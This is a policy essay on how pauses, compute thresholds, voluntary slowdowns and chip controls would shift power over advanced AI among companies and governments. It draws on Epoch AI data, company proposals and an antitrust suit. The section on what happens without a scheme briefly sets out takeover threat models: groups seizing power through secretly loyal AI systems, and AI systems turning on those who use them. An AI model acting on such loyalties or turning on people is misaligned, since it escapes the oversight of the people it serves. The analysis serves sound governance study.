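# Pauses, Compute Restrictions and Open Weights: Who Gains Control of Advanced AI

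## What power over advanced AI consists of, and who holds it now

Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed several ways to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals would pause the training of the most capable systems. Others would restrict the specialised chips that such training needs, or confine the work to a single project under public control. A related dispute concerns open weights, meaning trained models that developers publish for anyone to download, run and modify.

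Pauses, compute restrictions and open weights each change who controls advanced AI, though people mostly argue about them as safety questions. A rule that stops one company from training a larger model may leave another company ahead, and any rule needs people to write and enforce it. Whether a given policy would concentrate control of AI depends on what "control" means and how concentrated it already is.

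### Training, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with this file and enough hardware can run the model, a process called inference, and can train it further on a smaller scale. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

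*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Data, algorithms and finished weights are easy to copy and hard to keep from people. Chips are physical objects, which gives compute four properties that interest regulators. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A chip's owner can prevent others from using it. Anyone with access to the records can count chips and operations. A handful of firms dominate several steps in chip production.

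One training run takes far more compute than answering one user, but models give so many answers that inference already used most AI compute in early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. A company that lost permission to train could therefore keep a great deal of power through the models it already runs.

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a duty, a licence or a ban applies. The best-known example was in a US executive order of October 2023, which required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a threshold is easy to check, but compute tracks capability only loosely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, and labels both estimates speculative. If they are right, the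 2023 threshold would have applied to Grok 4 but not to GPT-5. Yet Grok 4, with more than seven times the estimated compute, scores 147.1 on Epoch's capability index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, with overlapping margins of error.

A pause stops a defined kind of development for a set time or until some condition holds. A slowdown lowers the rate of development without stopping it. A cap sets a ceiling, usually on training compute, and allows everything below it. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP and would quadruple every year if nobody intervened. After two years it would reach 16 × 10^26. A slowdown that allowed only a doubling each year would bring it to 4 × 10^26. A two-year pause and a cap at 10^26 would both keep it at 10^26, but the cap would let developers who were behind train up to the ceiling, while a pause on all new training above some lower level would stop them too.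 The cap would also let everyone keep improving algorithms, so models below the ceiling would keep getting better.

A pause, a slowdown and a cap also give whoever administers them different tasks. Someone has to declare a pause over, measure the rate under a slowdown, or revise the number in a cap as chips and algorithms improve.

### Four powers

To say that someone "controls AI" can mean at least four things:

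- The **power to build** is the ability to train the most capable models.
- The **power to use** is the ability to run a capable model at scale for one's own ends.
- The **power to permit** is the authority to decide who may train or run models, and when a restriction ends.
- The **power to enforce** is the ability to make others comply, by law, by control of chips or by force.

This is a working division for comparing schemes, and the field has no established taxonomy. The categories sometimes overlap. For example, a cloud company that refuses to rent out its chips uses the power to permit and the power to enforce at once.

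The four are worth separating because a policy can spread one while concentrating another. Public subsidies for compute are an example. Universities and small firms cannot afford the hardware that large AI companies use, so a government may give them credits to spend with commercial cloud providers. Sastry and colleagues note that credits are quick to administer, because they need no new institution, but that they can reinforce the power of the largest providers. Credits let more people build and use models, but the providers keep the chips, gain income and dependent customers, and still decide whom to serve. A further drawback for countries other than the United States and China is that the provider will probably be foreign. Whether such credits "democratise AI" therefore depends on which power is meant.

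*Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, a forum post prompted by a remark of the researcher Richard Ngo, separates three kinds of concentration: how few organisations develop leading models, how few provide them as a service, and how few decide what the systems do. It argues that development is becoming concentrated and provision is consolidating, but control remains diffuse because a great many users direct the systems through their own requests. Two people who disagree about whether AI is concentrated can therefore both be right if they have different kinds in mind.

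A commenter on the post objected that the axes form a chain of dependency. Whoever holds the models or the hardware can cut everyone else off, and the commenter expected this to happen during a takeoff, a period of very rapid growth in capability. The author replied with an analogy to rented servers. Amazon has the final say over its machines but depends on customers' money, so in practice it lets customers run what they like. Contracts and law could similarly protect AI users, as they do bank depositors. The author conceded that users' apparent control might be illusory, for instance if a government could have nationalised the systems all along.

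This answer holds only while renting a system out pays better than keeping it. If a model could do AI research on its own, its developer might gain more by using every available chip for that research than by selling access, and customers would lose their leverage. So what the post calls control, which is roughly the power to use, depends on someone else's permission. The three axes don't separately cover that permission or the means of enforcing a refusal, which are the powers most directly at stake in a comparison of pauses and licences.

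### Concentration and disempowerment

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They set three conditions for extreme concentration: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A large market share does not meet these conditions by itself.

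The requirement that others lose power matters because a company could build the only frontier model in the world and still answer to courts, customers and a legislature. It would meet part of the first condition and neither of the others. Stead and Hobbs describe several ways the rest might be met. Heads of state have always needed generals and officials, who could desert, but loyal AI systems could replace them. Ordinary people have had bargaining power because economies and armies needed them, and automation could take that power away.

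On this definition, how long an actor holds power matters as much as how large a share it holds. An authority that can stop all frontier training for one year, under a mandate that then expires, has great power but has not entrenched it. It would be much closer to entrenching that power if it could renew its own mandate.

### Who holds these powers now

Very few organisations build at the frontier. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four months to fourteen. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. In September 2026, the three highest scores listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*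 were 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The lead in advanced AI changes often, but among a small group of companies. GPT-4 held it for about a year from March 2023, and no later model has held it for much more than three months. The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, reported that the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that a model held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. That count somewhat overstates the rivalry between companies, because it includes cases where a company overtook its own model. The first five record-setters on Epoch AI's list of reasoning models are o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Only two of the four successions among them moved the record from one company to another, both times between OpenAI and Google.

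Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much AI hardware five American developers use. The estimates are in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak speed as the developer's chips. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose chips |
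|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Nearly all rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Presumably mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Nearly all rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Presumably mostly its parent company's, some rented |
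| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

So two of the three largest users own almost none of the compute they use. The owners are a different but overlapping group of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its estimate does not capture every chip. Google holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. It also supplies compute to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, once the largest AI data centre in the world, and Anthropic as its user. Private companies therefore already hold part of the power to permit frontier training, sometimes over their own competitors.

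The largest AI data centers now draw as much electricity as cities; the city of San Diego averages about 800 megawatts. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of these three is far from certain. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

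Shares of the existing compute stock can go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Current spending is a better guide to who will own compute in a few years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and their forecast spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion. Not all of this money goes to AI hardware, but AI accounts for much of the growth. The spending strains even these firms. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

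The developers' own spending has grown just as steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that same quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A newcomer without a rich parent company or backer has little chance of matching that. Even China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

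The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Nvidia faces competition from Google, which runs about three quarters of its compute on chips of its own design. Shipments of those chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But a second successful designer does not make the supply much less concentrated if designers have few alternatives to TSMC for making advanced chips.

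The power to use advanced AI looks more widely spread, at least by number of users. OpenAI serves around one billion people. In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between serving them and its own research and training. If that split held at the end of the year, each half was equivalent to roughly 870,000 H100s. The half serving users came to less than a thousandth of an H100 per person, while OpenAI used the other half for its own work.

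Governments hold most of the formal power to permit and enforce, and they have used it most clearly to restrict chip sales. In October 2022 the United States prohibited sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and it updated the rules a year later. The 2023 executive order asked American developers for notice of their large training runs but did not require them to get permission. Cloud companies have an informal version of the same power when computing capacity is scarce, because they have to choose which customers to supply. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply".

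### Where things may go without any scheme

In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours argues that AI could concentrate power even if nobody restricted its development. As AI takes over more work, it says, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, and large projects need fewer people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million today. Anyone organising work on that scale has to persuade those people that it is at least acceptable, which would not be necessary with an AI workforce. Whoever has the best systems gains the most, and companies already run some models that they do not release.

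Automating AI research is the most consequential step, because the first developer to do it might set off a feedback loop, in which better systems build better systems, and gain a permanent lead. A small group with that lead could seize existing institutions, perhaps through military systems secretly loyal to it. It could also grow so rich that institutions no longer constrained it, or confuse the public so thoroughly that no opposition formed. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of these routes matters most.

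80,000 Hours also gives reasons why AI might not concentrate power. Capabilities may level off, or the feedback loop may be weak, and followers would then catch up. People who have power now, including voters, will fight to keep it. Anyone planning to use AI systems to seize a country must also worry that the systems will turn on them.

The record since 2024 gives the sceptics some support, because followers have repeatedly caught up. But people still did most of the research in that period, and the argument is about what happens after that. There are signs that the period is ending. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has lately doubled about every month. AI compute is also already more concentrated than earnings. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output, as 80,000 Hours points out, whereas one company has a quarter of the AI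 compute. If compute comes to do a large part of the world's work, economic power may become more concentrated, as compute already is.

### The rule of comparison

A scheme should therefore be compared with what would probably happen without it, rather than with an equal distribution of power or the present one. Suppose that five companies build frontier models today, that only two would survive five years of open competition, and that a licensing scheme would keep three in business. The scheme would spread the power to build these models more widely than open competition would, even though fewer companies would hold it than today.

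The same reasoning applies to the extreme case. Let *p* be the probability that AI development ends in extreme concentration if nobody intervenes. A scheme lowers this to *q*, but it adds a new risk, *r*, that those who run the scheme use it to take or keep control; insiders might seize a centralised project, for example. If we treat the two routes as separate, the scheme reduces the danger only when

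*q* + *r* < *p*.

With invented figures of 20% for *p* and 10% for *q*, the scheme is in this respect worth having if *r* is 5% and harmful if *r* is 15%. Someone who compared it only with perfect equality would reject it in both cases, and would have to reject doing nothing too.

The new risk is real. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Nobody has measured *p*, and opinions about it depend largely on the feedback loop in AI research. If automated research would give its first owner a permanent lead, *p* is high, and even a scheme that gives a regulator a lot of authority could reduce the overall risk. If competitors would keep catching up within months, *p* is much lower, and the regulator could become the greater danger.

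## Slowdowns among companies: do they protect the leaders?

The leading AI companies could agree to slow down without a regulator, or one of them could decide on its own to train its next model later. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had all said by late September 2026 that they supported slowing down, though they disagreed about how to do it. Smaller companies replied that a slowdown would protect the firms now in the lead.

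### The lock-in argument

The smaller companies' case has four premises:

1. A freeze stops all developers where they stand, so the company with the best model on the first day still has it on the last.
2. Customers and investors go to the company with the best model.
3. That company spends the money on chips, staff and distribution, none of which the freeze covers.
4. Its followers would normally answer by building a better model, and the freeze forbids exactly that.

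If all four hold, the leaders end the freeze with firmer control over both building and using advanced AI than they had when it began.

David Bellamy told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a freeze would have held it there just as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said that firms in that position sell themselves to the incumbent or close. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a "privately coordinated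 slowdown" would favour the few labs that already have the most compute, capital and distribution. Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company, said that people should be sceptical of any firm that asks for regulation protecting its own position.

Apart from Bedoya, these critics all compete with the leaders and have an interest in the outcome, as do the leaders themselves. Bellamy's argument depends on how the models rank, but Frosst's would still hold if all the models were equally good, because the leaders would still own or rent more chips and reach more people.

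The evidence better supports Frosst. OpenAI has lost the top place on Epoch AI's index to Google at least once since 2024 and still built an audience of around a billion people, so a brief loss of the lead does not seem to drive customers away. Investors also fund companies that are near the top but not first. Anthropic's best model was second on the index in September 2026. In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. A freeze would therefore probably protect three or four companies from everyone else rather than hand the market to one.

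In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some critics said this would leave OpenAI selling the best model while its rivals paused. Others suspected that laggards wanted time to catch up. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered his own AI company that same month. The letter's wording fits the second suspicion better, because labs below GPT-4's level could have kept training until they reached it. No leading company adopted the pause, and GPT-4 still remained the best model for about a year.

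### What the companies propose

None of the leading companies has proposed the freeze that Bellamy describes. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He wanted companies to coordinate, and he promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

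In a second part, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks and give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow.

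Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable. Amodei intends this as a first limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI models help build more capable ones. The pause gives people time to study a new model before they use it to develop its successor.

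He wants Congress to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists what he thinks a law should contain:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with a government power to block unsafe models;
- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor;
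- safety standards that a company must meet before it goes on to more capable models.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get there first.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Amodei's. It proposes "evolving limits" on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and a series of capability thresholds. To cross a threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, that would mainly mean showing that people can still monitor what the model does.

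They suggest using perplexity to locate the thresholds. Perplexity, which has nothing to do with the company of that name, is a statistical measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct next piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea eight days earlier. He conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the company computes them on internal code.

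The two plans differ most over who would have the power to grant permission. Amodei would give it to a public agency or government-licensed testers. Altman and Brockman call for common standards among developers but name no one to verify them and no penalty for breaking them. Their company, OpenAI, was more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, backed by a new international organisation, and would have exempted smaller projects.

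The most detailed plan comes from outside the companies. On 18 November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies account publicly for their compute and then move most of it away from making models more capable. A company would first log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours. It would then convert the hours into a common unit, sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and the rest, and publish each group's share of its compute. An independent auditor would verify the shares. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, including safety research that has this side effect. They admit that the boundary is not sharp and suggest that AI systems and human staff sort the jobs together.

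In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. After reallocation, capabilities research falls to 19%, while serving customers rises to 51% and other research to 11%. They propose capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway feedback loop in AI research) by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. The think tank IFP prefers a conditional version, in which companies would shift resources only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

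A complete record of a company's chips matters even to people who dislike the cap. Without one, nobody could rule out that the company was obeying the limit on some chips and quietly ignoring it on the rest.

### A leader and a follower

Whether any of these plans would protect the leaders depends on who slows down. Suppose a leader gains 15 points a year on a capability index, about the recent rate at the frontier, and a follower improves just as fast but is six months behind. The gap is then 7.5 points.

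| Rule | Gap after one year | Position of the follower |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.5 points | Still six months behind |
| Both freeze | 7.5 points | No progress; six months of work remain when the freeze ends |
| Ceiling at the leader's present level | 0 | Draws level after six months |
| Both go at half speed | 7.5 points | Needs twelve months to cover the gap instead of six |
| Only the leader goes at half speed | 0 | Draws level after twelve months |

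The lock-in argument holds for the freeze and for an equal slowdown. The harm from an equal slowdown is easy to miss because the gap in points never changes. But the follower has to pay its staff and chip bills for twice as long before it can offer what the leader offers today, so it might face Bedoya's choice between selling the company and closing it. The argument fails under a ceiling or if only the leader slows down.

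This assumes that the follower progresses independently. If it learns by imitating the leader's models, slowing the leader slows the follower too, and the gap closes later or not at all. The follower may also catch up only temporarily under a ceiling. If the leader keeps buying chips and improving its algorithms during that time, it can pull away again once the ceiling is raised.

Anthropic's delay resembles the case in which only the leader slows. At 15 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. The real loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic's other research continues. But the leaders are very close together. In September, two points, or about seven weeks of progress, separated OpenAI's best model from Anthropic's. A leading company that waits six weeks alone therefore loses ground mainly to the other leaders, and Cohere gains much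 less than OpenAI or Google.

A common standard has a different effect. Altman and Brockman want one because, they say, the pause in training their best models that OpenAI began in September came "at a real competitive cost", and they had no way of knowing whether other labs held themselves to a comparable standard. A company that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up. A shared rule removes this penalty for being careful, as intended, but it also stops rivals from catching up, which is the one feature of a voluntary pause that spreads the power to build.

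It is harder to tell whether the 15% cap protects the leaders, because it limits a share of each company's compute rather than an amount. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of compute at the end of 2025, the cap would leave OpenAI the equivalent of roughly 261,000 H100 chips for capabilities research and SpaceXAI 92,000. OpenAI would still have 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If only OpenAI adopted the cap, and SpaceXAI put 64% of its compute into capabilities research as in Larsen and Dean's first example, SpaceXAI would have about 394,000, or about 50% more than OpenAI. Limiting both companies to the same absolute amount would make them equal, but the larger company would have to cut far more.

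Most of the compute freed by the cap would go to customers. This should make AI cheaper and more plentiful, so more people could use it. It would also give the companies with the most chips far more to sell. Their smaller competitors would have to compete with lower prices, and the leaders could spend the extra income on more chips, so that their 15% would amount to more compute.

Whether Amodei's proposed law would protect the leaders depends on which companies Congress decides to cover. He wants it to cover developers at or near the frontier. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a threshold Anthropic suggested in June 2026, under which the rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A follower below that threshold could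 use a new model in its research at once while the leader waited 60 to 90 days, which would narrow the gap. A follower equally far behind but with enough revenue to be covered would also have to wait. Lawfare noted that startups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions spare them the burden of compliance.

### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the four, who want to represent all other paying US subscribers,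 claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers will get less for their money.

The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down by private arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them as saying that this "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that a company acting alone may hold back for safety's sake, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reported.

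They first have to prove that there was an agreement. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay the day it appeared. They also point to a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several labs wrote that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. This evidence seems thin. American courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because rivals behave alike, and publicly endorsing an idea falls well short of agreeing with a competitor on a date or a rate of progress.

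But if the plaintiffs proved an agreement, safety might be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, and held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful must take the argument to Congress. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

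The case is still at an early stage. In October, the subscribers opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and take its part of the dispute to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since denied the request for separation, as *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November. That decision does not settle whether the companies made an unlawful agreement.

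A government rule would avoid most of the legal difficulty. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, and American law lets competitors lobby together even for rules that would hurt their rivals. Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning.

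For a company like Cohere, a waiver is the worst of these options because it makes private coordination lawful and lets the companies that take part set the terms. A bill at least passes through a legislature, where outsiders can testify against it, although large companies can afford more lobbyists and may still get the rule they want. Perplexity's warning therefore applies to a statute as much as to a private pact. Antitrust law can settle whether competitors were allowed to agree, but a lawful rule can still preserve their lead. The government route looks blocked for now, since President Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and opposes a slowdown.

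Larsen and Dean's disclosures might let companies slow down together without an agreement. Each company would choose its own allocation and publish the audited figures, so its rivals could see that it had slowed down and do the same. Competitors can get into antitrust trouble just for exchanging detailed commercial information, but the risk is lower if the figures are few and public.

### What the leaders give up, and what happens without a slowdown

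The most common reply to the lock-in argument is that a slowdown hurts the leaders most, because they have a lead to lose. There is some evidence of this for voluntary pauses, nearly all of it from the companies themselves. OpenAI says that its September pause was costly. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the company, quotes that warning and grants that it carries some weight, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences.

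The same post gives reasons to doubt that the sacrifice is large. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the new model's original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and it also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and two more models followed in November. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day that Amodei announced the delay. The rise proves little, because funds that track MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, but investors are very unlikely to have thought the delay a disaster.

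Embedded evaluators could in principle check the dates and the 14-day rule. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the labs with letting evaluators in, but reports that the labs have not granted the full access they promised, in order to protect their intellectual property. A follower deciding whether to trust a leader's pause therefore still depends largely on the leader's word.

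Even a slowdown that preserves the ranking may concentrate power less than a race would. Smaller firms already struggle to pay for frontier training, and faster progress at the top may widen the gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, WPXI reported.

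Suppose AI assistance doubles the leader's speed to 30 points a year while the follower stays at 15. Within a year, a gap of 7.5 points grows to 22.5, which would take the follower a year and a half to cover at its own speed. A rule that held both to 15 points a year would keep the gap at 7.5. Bellamy could fairly complain that the rule locked his institute into its place, but without it the institute would be three times as far behind after a year.

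If the follower gets the same assistance, the result is reversed. Both companies then gain 30 points a year, the gap stays at 7.5, and the follower needs three months to cover it. Limiting both to 15 points a year would double that to six months. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends largely on whether the speed-up stays private. There is reason to think it partly does, because companies use their models internally before they sell them. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, only its own researchers can use it to build the next one during those three months. A waiting period of 90 days would cancel that head start, provided that the company did not postpone the release.

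## Compute thresholds and chip controls: who may permit and switch off

A private slowdown depends on promises that outsiders can barely check. A government can control the hardware instead. It can require a licence for large training runs, record who owns which chips, block chip exports, or make manufacturers build chips that stop working without permission. These measures all shift some of the power to permit and enforce from companies to officials, and some also affect which companies can build advanced AI.

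### Why compute can be governed, and by whom

AI chips are easy to detect, withhold and count, and few firms make them. According to the paper by Sastry and colleagues, this lets a government see who is training large models, steer computing power towards some projects and away from others, and stop people who break the rules.

Whatever the purpose of the rules, a government can find a large training run as easily when the developer is a political opponent as when the developer is reckless. The concentrated supply chain makes enforcement easy, because officials need the cooperation of only a few companies. It also leaves a developer who is refused chips without another supplier. Because TSMC makes the great majority of advanced chips, its refusal can end a project, whereas a refusal from one of a hundred chipmakers would only delay it.

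*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues that defends the longer paper, warns that centralised control of compute invites abuse. Companies may try to make the regulator serve their interests, and officials may use their new authority corruptly or to gain more power. The summary also notes that several of the longer paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and says suspicion on those grounds is healthy.

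They propose five guardrails:

- leave small-scale computing, and computing unrelated to AI, outside the rules;
- use methods of checking that protect privacy;
- restrict compute in advance only where the possible harm is too great for anyone to compensate afterwards;
- review thresholds and lists of controlled chips regularly;
- bind the regulator with limits on what it may demand and from whom, and with procedures such as public consultation, judicial review and protection for whistleblowers.

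The first of these protects ordinary users and small firms, and the last lets a company challenge a refusal, but both are hard to maintain.

### The instruments

A compute threshold can trigger a duty to report, which gives officials information, or a duty to obtain a licence, which gives them a veto. Whoever sets the threshold also has power, because moving it changes which developers the law covers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for a "pause button" whose authors include a member of the campaign group PauseAI. It recommends that an expert panel revise thresholds regularly and that regulators be able to act quickly on the results. It cites the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the figure without a full vote of Parliament. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it lets the Commission,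 an executive body, decide which developers the law covers.

Customer checks give cloud companies a policing role. A provider already knows which chips a customer rents, how many and when, and how much internet traffic reaches them. Heim and colleagues explain that this information is often enough to tell training from inference, since a cluster serving users needs constant traffic while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. The provider could therefore report a large training run without looking at the customer's data. But the largest providers include Google and Microsoft, which would be checking on competitors.

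A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is. It doesn't stop anyone from training a model, but most stronger measures depend on it because officials cannot seize or inspect chips they cannot find. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose starting the record at the factory and following each chip through every sale.

Limits built into chips come in two kinds, with different consequences for who holds power. The first kind is fixed at manufacture. Heim and colleagues describe a chip that could make fast connections to only a small number of others, so it would be useful for modest work but poor for frontier training. No such chip exists yet. If one did, its limit would require no decisions after the sale, and nobody could use it to threaten a particular customer.

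The second kind is renewable. Under "offline licensing", a chip needs a digital permit to keep working, and the permit expires. The issuer can stop the chip by not renewing the permit. It therefore keeps power over every customer for as long as the customer uses the hardware, unless several parties hold the keys jointly, as some plans for an international halt propose. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that not all the mechanisms requiring modified hardware are ready for use.

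### American chip controls at the end of 2026

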